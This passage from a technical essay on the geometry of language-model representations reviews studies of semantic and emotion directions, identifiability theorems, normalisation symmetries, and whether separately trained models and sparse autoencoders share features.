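The same caution applies to a later claim about categories. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), Park, Choe and colleagues argue that changing a bird to a fish should leave it just as much an animal. The vector for "bird" should therefore be the vector for "animal" plus a refinement at right angles to it. Writing p for the parent category's vector and c for the child's, the prediction is

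(c − p) · p = 0

The values were near zero in Gemma's whitened unembeddings. Critics then ran the same analysis on categories of about a hundred unrelated words each, and these also gave values near zero. So did joy and sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

Arbitrary groups of words can pass this test. Suppose N token vectors of length L point in unrelated directions, so the dot product of any two different vectors is zero. Let the parent's vector p be the average of all N, and the child's vector c the average of any n of them. Then p · p and c · p both equal L²/N, so c · p − p · p is zero whatever the words mean. This happens because the child's tokens are also among the parent's. If c and p came from separate tokens, c · p would be zero, and with 100 tokens for the parent and 25 for the child, the cosine in the test would be −0.45.

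Park and colleagues responded with better controls, splitting the data behind each vector to break the link created by shared tokens. Shuffled words then failed the test and real categories still passed, so the result is not purely an artefact. They also replied that joy and sadness are separable, since some contexts make both words more likely. That is consistent with their definition of "separable", but it means that steering away from joy need not produce sadness.

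Even a genuine hierarchy of concepts may arise without a special mechanism. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) compared how often words appear near each other with their distance in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. In their fit for a taxonomy of organisms, the association between two words falls by about 71% with each step between them. They prove that vectors built from such statistics separate broad branches first, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish.

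Both simple word embeddings and Gemma's unembeddings showed this pattern. The co-occurrence model also reproduced the near-orthogonality of parent and child, though never exactly. One weakness of this last comparison is that parent and child still shared many tokens, because Nava and Wyart estimated each vector from an independently chosen 70% of the category's tokens.

Marinov and colleagues report that the languages of one family form a *simplex*, a shape such as a triangle or tetrahedron. By itself this is weak evidence, because any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron. The unequal distances are more informative, because closely related languages are nearer to each other.

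### Where the correlations come from

The correlations between semantic dimensions probably did not arise by chance. A model represents far more features than it has coordinates, so some must overlap, an arrangement known as *superposition*. But random directions have cosines far smaller than the 0.1 to 0.3 found between these dimensions, and the model has more than enough coordinates to make all 28 perpendicular. Most importantly, chance overlaps would not correlate with the survey results at 0.76.

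Besides chance, scales can overlap because all tokens vary strongly along a few directions. For example, if the positive word in most antonym pairs is also the more common one, every scale may partly reflect word frequency, and the scales will overlap for that reason. Kozlowski and colleagues did not test this. It could inflate the overlaps between evaluative scales, but it would not easily explain which particular scales are correlated.

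A real correlation in language is the better explanation. The co-occurrence results show that word statistics alone can produce orderly geometry. Kozlowski and Boutyline also cite an older study of word embeddings trained on American print media from successive periods, in which the angle between gender and intelligence followed long-term changes in how people understood the relationship. The method stayed the same while the texts and the angle changed. These correlations therefore reflect how people use words, including their stereotypes, and need not hold for the things the words name.

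Scherbakov and colleagues stress that a direction depends on the opposite chosen, so the researcher's choice of antonyms also affects the correlations. Suppose two unrelated scales are each built from ten antonym pairs, and one pair appears in both lists. If all the other difference vectors are perpendicular, the two averages will have a cosine of 0.1 from that pair alone. Two shared pairs would give 0.2, the middle of the range that Kozlowski and colleagues found. Even without shared words, a list can lean towards evaluation if its author chooses a pleasant word for one pole and an unpleasant word for the other.

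Small word lists also have the opposite effect, because independent errors in two directions pull their cosine towards zero. If repeated estimates of each direction had a cosine of 0.5, a true overlap of 0.4 would appear as about 0.2. The published cosines could therefore be too high or too low. Repeating the estimates with several lists for each scale, with no words in common, would show which.

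### The structure of emotion vectors

Emotion vectors avoid the antonym problem because researchers can build them without naming opposites. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. To build each vector, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text, though the results were broadly the same without this step.

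The first principal component of these vectors explained 26% of the variance and the second 15%. For the 45 emotions that also appeared in a human study, the first component correlated at 0.81 with *valence*, how pleasant an emotion is, and the second at 0.66 with *arousal*, how intense it is. Valence and arousal resemble evaluation and activity. So antonym lists can't be the only cause of the low-dimensional structure, although the model wrote the stories and may have exaggerated the usual associations. Sofroniew and colleagues treat the result as an unsurprising sanity check, because a simple embedding of the emotion words might show the same structure.

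Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found a plane whose coordinates correlate with human valence and arousal ratings for 44,000 words. This is good evidence that the plane exists, but because they fitted its axes to the model's own ratings of valence and arousal, it can't show that these two dimensions dominate the representation.

In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) dispute the idea that the space is simple. They trained a classifier for each pair of emotions on Reddit comments that people had labelled by emotion, and treated its accuracy as the distance between the two. A two-dimensional map of these distances matched human ratings significantly in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B and in 17 of 32 layers of Mistral 7B. But the variance was spread across many components, as measured by the *participation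 ratio*, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances of the components. The ratio equals 1 if one component has all the variance and k if k components share it equally. It was about 17 for 20 emotions in Gemma, and 9 to 14 for 16 emotions in Mistral.

The Gemma figure is weaker counterevidence than it appears. The classifiers averaged over 90% accuracy in every layer, so most distances were close to the maximum and therefore to one another. Twenty equidistant points have a participation ratio of 19 regardless of the underlying activations. Still, even in Claude the first two components leave 59% of the variance unexplained, so they capture an emotion's general character but lose much of what distinguishes, say, guilt from fear.

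These emotion studies compare the models with human ratings of valence and arousal only, so they do not settle the status of potency. Evaluation is the only dimension that appears clearly in all four of the survey, the embeddings, the middle layers and the emotion vectors. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that the first three components in the middle layers together span nearly the same space as the survey's, but only the first, evaluation, closely matches its human counterpart.

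## What the training loss fixes and what it leaves free

The training loss depends only on the probabilities a model gives to tokens. The overlap between two semantic dimensions is the cosine of the angle between their directions, which depends on the choice of coordinates. Two models can therefore have the same probability for every token in every context but different angles between the directions for the same two dimensions.

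### Changing the coordinates

The final hidden state h and a token's unembedding vector u affect the token's score only through their product. Take any invertible matrix A, replace every h by Ah, and replace every u by (Aᵀ)⁻¹u. Then

(Ah) · ((Aᵀ)⁻¹u) = hᵀAᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹u = h · u

No score changes, so neither do the probabilities or the loss.

Suppose A doubles the first of two coordinates and halves the second. The matching change to the unembedding vectors halves the first and doubles the second. Suppose also that the kind–cruel difference between unembedding vectors is (1, 1) and the soft–hard difference is (1, −1), so the two are at right angles. After the change they are (0.5, 2) and (0.5, −2), with a cosine of (0.25 − 4)/4.25, or about −0.88. A hidden state at (3, 1) moves to (6, 0.5), and its dot products with the two differences are still 4 and 2. Judged by their angle, kindness and softness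 are unrelated before the change and nearly opposite after it, yet the model produces the same text.

Every such change keeps parallel vectors parallel, and a linear probe w has the same outputs once it is replaced by (Aᵀ)⁻¹w. Lengths, angles and principal components can change. Cosines under the causal inner product stay the same because the covariance Σ changes along with the vectors. If the token vectors in the example had equal variance in both coordinates at first, their variances are in the ratio 1 to 16 afterwards, and whitening puts (0.5, 2) and (0.5, −2) back at right angles. Whitened cosines between token differences therefore depend only on the model's predictions, whether or not the cosines match human ratings.

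### What equal predictions guarantee

An *identifiability theorem* states how far a model's observable behaviour determines its hidden quantities. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020), Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved that, under certain conditions, linear changes like the one above are the only freedom the final layer has. Their proof is short. Let f(x) and f′(x) be the final hidden states that two models produce for a context x, and suppose that the models give every token the same probability. The logarithm of the ratio between tokens a and b must then match:

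(u_a − u_b) · f(x) = (u′_a − u′_b) · f′(x)

With d coordinates, one picks d pairs of tokens and makes their differences the columns of two matrices, L for the first model and L′ for the second. This gives Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and therefore

f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ f(x)

The matrix multiplying f(x) does not depend on x, so the same linear map relates the two models' final hidden states in every context. If a linear probe can recover a property from one model's states, another linear probe can recover it equally well from the other's.

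The theorem assumes that the models have the same vocabulary and width and make exactly the same predictions. It also assumes *diversity*, which means that the token differences span the whole space, so that L and L′ have inverses. This requires at least one more token than there are coordinates, and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 is easily large enough.

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) dropped the assumptions of diversity and equal width and found that predictions then determine less about a model's representations. Suppose a model's vectors have three coordinates, but the differences between its token vectors all lie in the plane of the first two. The third coordinate of h then affects no probability. Of three models with the same predictions, one could use that coordinate to record whether a text is British, another could hold a distorted version of the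 same record, and the third could leave it empty. Only the parts of h and u that contribute to the scores must be linearly related between models, so two vectors that are parallel in one model need not be fully parallel in another.

Within the contributing part, parallelism is a fact about predictions. The step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" there exactly when

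log [ p(easy) / p(easiest) ] = β log [ p(lucky) / p(luckiest) ]

in every context, for some constant β other than zero. Either all models with a given set of predictions have this regularity or none do. At the output, then, a shared direction for superlatives reflects a regularity in how the model expects people to use words.

Agreement between models does not show that a dimension is correct. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out that such results relate two learned representations to each other, not to the factors that produced the data. For example, both models could have a single direction that mixes kindness with politeness.

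### When predictions are only close

Separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions. Even a perfect training procedure might not make their predictions identical because, as Marconato and colleagues note, these models give every sequence a nonzero probability, while some sequences never occur. So it matters whether the theorem still holds approximately when the predictions are close.

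The usual measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

KL(p, q) = Σ_y p(y) ln [ p(y) / q(y) ]

The KL divergence between distributions p and q is the extra loss from predicting with q when tokens follow p, measured in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to matching their representations.

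In the construction's first model, the unembedding vectors all have length ρ and point in different directions, and each hidden state is closest in direction to one token's vector. The second model shuffles the tokens among these vectors so that former neighbours are far apart, and moves the hidden states with their tokens. As ρ grows, both models become almost certain of the same token in each context. In a simulation, the KL divergence between the models fell from 0.89 nats at ρ = 3 to 0.0001 at ρ = 18. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates two sets of vectors exactly, never rose above 0.001.

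This is possible because KL weights each difference in log probability by the token's probability. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the logarithms differ by 6.9, but this adds only about 0.000006 nats to the KL. Two models can therefore differ greatly in geometry with little effect on KL, as long as the differences mainly affect tokens that both models give very low probability.

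Nielsen and colleagues found a related effect in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with only two coordinates in the final representation. In one run, trucks lay between cars and ships; in another, they lay between cars and horses. The test losses were nearly equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the two runs' predictions were not close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1 nats between them. Two coordinates are very few for ten classes, and in a separate experiment on synthetic data, wider networks made more similar predictions and had more similar representations.

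A different measure of closeness does provide a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, took the squared difference between two models' centred scores, added it up over all tokens and averaged it over contexts. This counts an improbable token as much as a likely one. When the distance is small enough, a linear map nearly matches the two representations. The KL limits this distance only if no probability falls below some floor τ, and then only through

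squared score distance ≤ [ 4 (ln τ)² / τ ] × KL

With 100,000 tokens, τ can be at most one in 100,000, so the multiplier is at least 53 million. A KL of 0.001 nats then guarantees only that the squared distance is below about 53,000, a bound too loose to be useful in practice.

The 2026 paper also tested image networks, called students, that were trained to imitate another network, the teacher. On artificial pictures of birds, students trained to minimise KL named the species at least as well as the teacher, but linear probes on their representations identified attributes such as crest colour only slightly more often than the 3% expected by chance. For the best students trained to match the teacher's scores, probe accuracy was within 17 percentage points of the teacher's. These students also had a lower KL from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it, so some of the difference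 may be due to how well training worked with each method.

Ordinary language leaves less room for such hidden differences, because the shuffling construction works when each context has one overwhelmingly likely next token. After "She was always very", both "kind" and "cruel" are plausible, and a model that gets their ratio wrong has a higher loss. This is a reason to expect models to agree on common semantic dimensions, although these theorems do not guarantee it. The loss should constrain models least on pairs of tokens that are rarely plausible in the same context, such as "kind" and a fragment of computer code.

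### Why normalisation leaves rotations

The first theorem allows any invertible linear change, including severe stretching. Inside a transformer, there is less freedom. Each module reads the residual stream through a normalisation step, and so does the unembedding. In many current models this step is RMSNorm, which keeps a vector's direction but sets its length to a constant:

n(h) = √d h / |h|

Because of this normalisation step, we can't double one coordinate of the stream, halve another, and then undo the change by adjusting the weights of every later module, as we could without it. Ignoring the factor √d, the states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) all have length one. Doubling the first coordinate, halving the second and renormalising leaves the first two states unchanged but moves the third to (0.97, 0.24). No linear map can bring the third back while leaving the first two in place,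 because a linear map that leaves those two in place leaves every vector in place.

Rotation preserves length, so rotating before normalisation gives the same result as rotating after it. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, prove that later weights can absorb only rotations and reflections, combined with a uniform change of scale. In practice, changing the scale can still slightly alter the result, because RMSNorm includes a small constant to avoid division by zero. *ARO* (2026) explains that the same rotation must apply throughout the network because all layers share one residual stream. Every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream must change to match.

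Real normalisation layers also multiply each coordinate by a learned number, its *gain*. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that one can fold the gains into the weights that come next. Anyone measuring angles between unembedding vectors should do this first. If a model has separate embedding and unembedding tables, its final gains could double one coordinate and halve another while the unembedding vectors are scaled the opposite way, as in the earlier example. Multiplying the coordinates of (0.5, 2) and (0.5, −2) by the gains 2 and ½ gives (1, 1) and (1, −1) again.

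The older LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, first subtracts the average of the coordinates, and this singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) reports that reordering the coordinates, with matching changes to the weights, preserved the scores of both GPT-2 and TinyLlama, an RMSNorm model. Flipping the signs of individual coordinates preserved only TinyLlama's scores. According to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), moving the subtraction into neighbouring weights turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm and restores the freedom to rotate.

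*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) points out that the wider freedom remains inside the attention heads. A basic head compares two positions by taking the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. This product has the same form as h · u, so stretching the queries along one direction and shrinking the keys by the same factor leaves it unchanged. The angles between a head's keys are therefore not necessarily meaningful, even though angles between directions in the residual stream are.

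### Why two models need not be a rotation apart

Normalisation restricts how a given model can be rewritten, but it does not make a second model a rewritten copy of the first. Suppose the directions for kindness and gentleness are 30 degrees apart in one model and 60 degrees apart in another. Under normalisation, a change of coordinates cannot alter either angle, so no rotation can map the first pair onto the second.

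For each word, Murphy and Brostow compute the direction at a chosen layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, either next or later. Once each model's word vectors are centred on their average, a rotation and a change of scale map one model's vectors onto another's if and only if the dot products between pairs of words in one model are proportional to those in the other. To a first approximation, this means that pushing either model towards "dog" must raise "puppy" and "carburettor" in the same proportions. The normalisation step does not ensure this. When they replaced LayerNorm in an image classifier with a function that does not rescale the whole vector, a rotation still worked as well, relative to the best linear map, as it had before. They conjecture that models come to agree because the models learn about the same world, but they leave testing this to future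 work.

If two models made exactly equal predictions across sufficiently varied contexts, their normalised final-layer states would differ only by a rotation or reflection. Once the gains are folded into the unembedding vectors, the identifiability theorem implies that a linear map relates the two sets of states. Both sets lie on a sphere of the same radius, and with enough variety in the contexts, only a rotation or reflection can map one set to the other. This argument fails when the predictions are unequal, so how well a rotation fits two real training runs has to be measured.

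Even equal predictions would not determine the representations in earlier layers, where researchers usually steer models, because two networks can reach the same output by different intermediate steps. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate representations as an open problem.

### What it costs to merge two contexts

The loss also determines which differences a single model has to represent. Let two contexts have the true next-token distributions p₁ and p₂, and let w₁ and w₂ be their shares of the occurrences, adding up to one. If the model gives both contexts the same final hidden state, it must make the same prediction for both. The best it can do is to predict the weighted mixture m = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂. Since the KL is the extra loss from using the wrong distribution, the average cost per occurrence is

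w₁ KL(p₁, m) + w₂ KL(p₂, m)

Training forces a distinction when failing to make it would raise the loss enough to affect what the model learns. If the loss would not rise, or would rise too little to have any effect, the distinction is unforced.

Suppose the next word is "kind" with probability 0.9 in one context and 0.7 in the other. The contexts are equally common and agree on the relative chances of all other words. Averaging the two distributions gives "kind" a probability of 0.8. Using this average for both contexts adds a loss of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037 nats, in the first context and 0.7 ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.028 nats, in the second. The average is 0.032 nats. If the two contexts together fill one position in a million, merging them raises the loss per token by only 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ nats.

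| Probability of "kind" in each context | Shares of occurrences | Cost per occurrence (nats) | Cost per token at one position in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 50:50 | 0.37 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 50:50 | 0.032 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 99:1 | 0.0015 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.81 and 0.79 | 50:50 | 0.00031 | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | any | 0 | 0 |

When the gap is small, the extra loss from merging two contexts grows with the square of the gap, so a gap of 0.2 adds about a hundred times as much loss as a gap of 0.02. The extra loss also depends on how often each context occurs. When 99% of occurrences belong to one context, the mixture is almost the same as that context's own distribution. Merging then raises the loss by about 0.00002 nats per occurrence in the common context and about 0.15 in the rare one. A model can therefore predict badly in a rare context while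 its average loss hardly changes.

### Contexts that differ only later

Two contexts can have the same next word and still need different representations. After both "The capital of France" and "The capital of Italy", the next word is very likely to be "is". A model that did not distinguish the two contexts would have no higher loss on "is", but it would then have to split its probability between "Paris" and "Rome", raising its loss on that word by up to ln 2 (0.69 nats). Because of attention, a hidden state can affect predictions well beyond the next token. A test of whether training forces a distinction must therefore compare the distributions over entire continuations.

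By this standard, few differences in natural text are entirely unforced. "Grey" and "gray" mean the same, but a writer who uses "grey" is more likely to write "colour" later. A better candidate for an unforced difference is the last digit of a timestamp in a server log, provided that nothing later in the log repeats or depends on it.

The difference must be represented at some layer, but not at every layer. Later positions don't use the top layer's output at "Italy", so France and Italy can have the same representation there as long as the country can still be recovered at later positions from a lower layer. A probe on the top layer could then show no difference between two contexts that are well separated in the middle layers.

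### Why harmless merging is optional

The loss goes up when a model merges two contexts with different continuations into one hidden state. When the continuations are the same, the loss by itself doesn't reward merging, because separate hidden states can produce the same predictions just as well.

If a model gives every token the same probability in two contexts, the difference between any two tokens' output vectors has the same dot product with both final-layer hidden states. When these differences span the space, the two states must be identical. Earlier layers have no such constraint. Even at the final layer, the states can remain apart if the model's predictions differ slightly, for example over tokens that are nearly impossible in both contexts.

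Other factors in training may favour merging or work against it. One is *capacity*, the limited room a model has for separate features. If keeping a useless distinction interferes with a useful one, dropping the useless one lowers the loss on other text, where the useful one matters. This pressure should be weak in a model with plenty of room.

*Weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, can change a model's weights even when no prediction improves. Suppose training adds to the loss 0.00005 times the sum of the squared weights. If separating the contexts with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 takes extra weights whose squares sum to 0.001, those weights add 5 × 10⁻⁸ to the loss. The separation reduces the prediction loss by only 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ per token, so the total loss is lower without it. This assumes that the extra weights serve no other purpose. If weights that the model needs anyway also carry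 the difference forward, weight decay won't remove it.

*Optimisation*, the process by which training reaches its final weights, matters because it starts from random weights. These give different tokens different embeddings, so many distinctions that the prediction loss does not force exist before training begins. The loss does not push the model to remove them, though training on other text may change them.

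A model may also be slow to learn a distinction that training forces. Telling a probability of 0.9 from one of 0.7 at two standard errors takes about thirty occurrences of each context. If the two contexts together fill one position in a million, that means about 60 million tokens. Large models train on trillions, so even an added loss of 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ per token may be large enough to matter, although gradient descent may use the evidence far less efficiently than a simple count would. If two forms of the same fact start out with separate vectors, training may also build the same knowledge around each, since the prediction loss doesn't penalize storing it twice.

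## Whether repeated training runs learn the same dimensions

The loss does not determine a model's coordinates, so a direction from one training run will usually have an unrelated meaning in another. The two runs may still match on everything that doesn't depend on coordinates, such as which words are close together and how much the direction for kindness overlaps with the direction for softness. Researchers test this by training the same architecture on the same data with different random seeds.

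### Fifty runs of one recipe

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained 45 new versions of Pythia, a family of open language models from 2023. They used nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which makes ten runs per size with the originals. All the runs used the Pile, a collection of English documents. The seed determined both the initial weights and how documents were packed into training sequences, so these runs can't show which of the two caused a difference between runs.

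Accuracy on multiple-choice tests varied little between models of the same size trained with different seeds, except in two runs. The team also trained linear probes for seven properties, including sentiment, topic and part of speech, and the scores changed over training in much the same way for every seed. This is good evidence that a probe can read sentiment from each run's representations, but weaker evidence that the runs represent sentiment in the same way, because two probes can score equally even if sentiment overlaps with formality in only one of the models. The team measured angles between probes only for successive checkpoints of a single run.

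Individual answers were much less consistent than average scores. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the share of questions on which two runs give the same answer and c is the share expected by chance. Late in training, κ was about 0.5. If answers are spread evenly over four options, c is 0.25 and the two runs agree on 62.5% of questions. Their predictions are therefore far from equal, and the theorem that equal predictions imply linearly related representations can't settle whether the runs learned the same dimensions.

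The two exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters. Their loss spiked during training and their accuracy dropped suddenly. Van der Wal and colleagues computed statistics of each checkpoint's weights, such as their size and variance, and fitted a statistical model that used them to assign each checkpoint to one of five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order. The two exceptions entered one state too early, skipped the usual next one and later returned to an earlier state. These departures began long before their accuracy dropped. The published probe scores are averaged over seeds, so they don't show whether the two exceptions also lost or rearranged any semantic dimensions.

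### The same layout from different parts

Two training runs can produce the same overall organisation even if different components are responsible for it. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared four training runs, with different random seeds, of a two-layer model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. To estimate whether each head's weights favour or suppress a token in its context, they perturbed the weights and recorded how the loss on that token changed relative to the overall loss. They then projected the resulting 16 numbers per token onto a map.

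In all four runs, the same kinds of token, such as word beginnings, numbers and repeated phrases, tended to occupy the same parts of the map, though the heads that predicted repeated phrases differed between runs. The team compared the maps mainly by eye and looked at types of token, not semantic dimensions. In the run they studied most closely, a single component explained 95% of the variance at the end of training, so a long, thin map was almost inevitable.

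An older result suggests that individual neurons are mostly specific to one run. Researchers can compare MLP neurons across runs without fitting a rotation, because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues correlated the activity of neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had counterparts consistently active on the same inputs. The models could still share semantic dimensions, because a dimension can combine many neurons.

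### Fitting a rotation

Researchers usually undo the difference in coordinates between two runs by fitting a *Procrustes rotation*, the rotation or reflection that best maps one run's vectors onto the matching vectors from the other.

One begins by running both models on the same text and recording their activations at the same layer. This gives two tables, A and B, with one row per token and one column per coordinate. Subtracting each model's average activation centres both sets of points on zero. The task is then to find the rotation or reflection R that minimises the sum of squared differences between AR and B. Because R does not change lengths,

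‖AR − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(RᵀAᵀB)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R, so the best R makes that trace as large as possible.

A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, writes AᵀB as USVᵀ. Here U and V are rotations or reflections, and S is a diagonal matrix with no negative entries. The trace becomes tr(S VᵀRᵀU). Since VᵀRᵀU is itself a rotation or reflection, none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1. The trace is therefore largest when VᵀRᵀU is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and this gives

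R = UVᵀ

If the second model is an exact rotated copy of the first, this procedure recovers the rotation and leaves no error. Otherwise, the remaining error comes from a real difference between the models. In the earlier example, kindness and gentleness were 30 degrees apart in one model and 60 in the other. The best rotation lines up the midpoints of the two pairs and leaves each direction 15 degrees from its counterpart, a cosine of 0.97. The score after rotation can therefore be high even when the relationship between two dimensions differs considerably between the models.

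### One dictionary on nine models

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) applied this method to nine Pythia runs with 70 million parameters each, training a sparse autoencoder on one run's activations and using it to reconstruct the activations of the others. The score was explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always predicting the average activation, and negative for anything worse.

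The average score ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 without a rotation, depending on the point in the residual stream, and from 0.85 to 0.99 after a Procrustes rotation. McCann used the same SAE before and after the rotation, so the improvement can't come from retraining it. This is the most direct evidence that the activations of separate runs have similar shapes in different coordinates.

The high scores are weaker evidence about meaning, however, because explained variance depends mostly on the few directions in which activations vary most. In a much smaller model trained to match brackets, McCann found that random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored 0.94 to 0.98. An SAE can therefore score well on vectors that carry no information about the text.

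A more informative test is whether a dictionary entry is active on the same tokens in two runs. McCann correlated each entry's strength across tokens between runs. In the Pythia models, the average correlation rose from 0.01–0.08 before rotation to 0.25–0.44 after. Between 15% and 51% of entries had a correlation above 0.5, depending on the layer. One rotation recovers a good deal of shared structure, but many individual entries still differ substantially. Some of these differences may come from poor dictionaries, because McCann trained each Pythia SAE on only 65,536 tokens.

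McCann also built steering vectors for sentiment, numerical size and a task involving names, and added them to models from other training runs without rotating them. They changed the output distribution 1.8 to 10 times as much as they did in the original run. He calls this "inverted" transfer, but he used KL divergence, which measures the size of a change and not its direction, so it can't show that a vector pushed sentiment the wrong way. A vector that is meaningless in the new coordinates could also disrupt the output. A next experiment could rotate the sentiment vector into the second model's coordinates and check whether it makes that model's text more positive. McCann recommends rotating vectors but reports no results for steering with rotated ones.

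### Whether the rotation is random

McCann makes the further claim that the fitted rotations are indistinguishable from random ones. His main measure is the distance between R and the identity matrix I. For a space with d coordinates,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

The trace of a random rotation is typically within about 1 of zero, so the distance should be close to √(2d). With d = 512, that is 32.00, give or take about 0.03, and McCann's average was 31.99.

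Many orderly matrices would give the same result. For example, a matrix that moves every coordinate one place along, and the last to the front, has a trace of zero and so a distance of exactly 32. It would also pass McCann's second test, which checks that the matrix's eigenvalues are spread around a circle as a random rotation's would be. McCann showed that the fitted matrices are not close to any reordering of coordinates, but the same shift along a different set of axes would pass that test too. The results are therefore consistent with random rotations but don't establish that the fitted matrices are random.

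Random initial weights favour no direction in the residual stream, so it would not be surprising if two runs learned different coordinates. Within one run, the coordinates partly persist. McCann found a distance of 16.81 between an early and a final checkpoint of one model, about half the value for separate runs, though he measured this at only one layer.

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation between runs. McCann trained a separate SAE on each run, in which each entry has a decoder vector that it contributes to the reconstruction. Without applying any rotation, McCann matched each decoder vector to the closest one in another run, and the average cosine was 0.91 to 0.93 at most layers. If the two dictionaries differed by a random rotation, the best match for an entry would have a cosine of only about 0.16, given about 4,000 entries in 512 dimensions.

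The match may arise because all the SAEs started from the same random weights and moved little during their short training. This is a conjecture, since McCann does not state which seeds he used to initialise them, but it is likelier than his explanation that the decoders align while the encoders read from rotated coordinates. His explanation doesn't account for the match, because the decoders have to reconstruct activations in the rotated coordinates too.

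Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection had the same initial seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2026), Paulo and Belrose suggest that this accounts for another group's success in matching entries across layers. Retraining McCann's SAEs from different seeds would show whether a shared seed also accounts for the matches he found. His result with the fitted rotation would stand either way, since he fitted the rotation to activations and not to decoder vectors.

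These results all come from one independent researcher, who used very small models. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a shorter account of the work, McCann asks for scrutiny of the claim about randomness and says he has not tested models with 10 billion parameters or more.

### When the instrument varies

EleutherAI, a research group, measured how far SAEs of the same model disagree by training two on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same data in the same order, and only their initial weights differed. An algorithm paired the entries of one SAE with those of the other to make the average cosine similarity as high as possible, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. An entry counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine above 0.7 in each case. By this measure, 53% of entries were shared. Paulo and Belrose later reported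 42% for the same layer and dictionary size.

Larger dictionaries agree less across training runs. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) provide figures for smaller dictionaries. The models and matching rules differ between studies, so only the general trend is comparable.

| Source | Dictionary entries | Matched across SAE seeds |
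|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | 15 | 93% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 92% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 4,096 | 87% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 | 55% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | about 32,000 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

An entry without a match may still describe something that both dictionaries represent. One SAE might use three vectors 120 degrees apart, which are enough to reconstruct any point in a plane. A second SAE might use the same three vectors turned by 60 degrees, so that each has a cosine of 0.5 with its nearest counterpart. No entry would count as shared, although both dictionaries cover the same plane.

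Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, an entry in one SAE had a counterpart in about 75% of the others. Most entries reappeared in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The unstable entries from different SAEs occupied much the same region of the space, even though the individual vectors differed. This region has an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so sharing it is a much looser agreement than sharing a plane.

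*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) supports the same explanation. An attribution graph shows how SAE entries at one layer affect those at a later one. Matching each entry to only one entry in another seed's SAE reproduced 0.22 of the graph by the paper's score. Allowing combinations of a few entries raised this to 0.57. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from different ways of dividing up the same activations, though a good deal remained.

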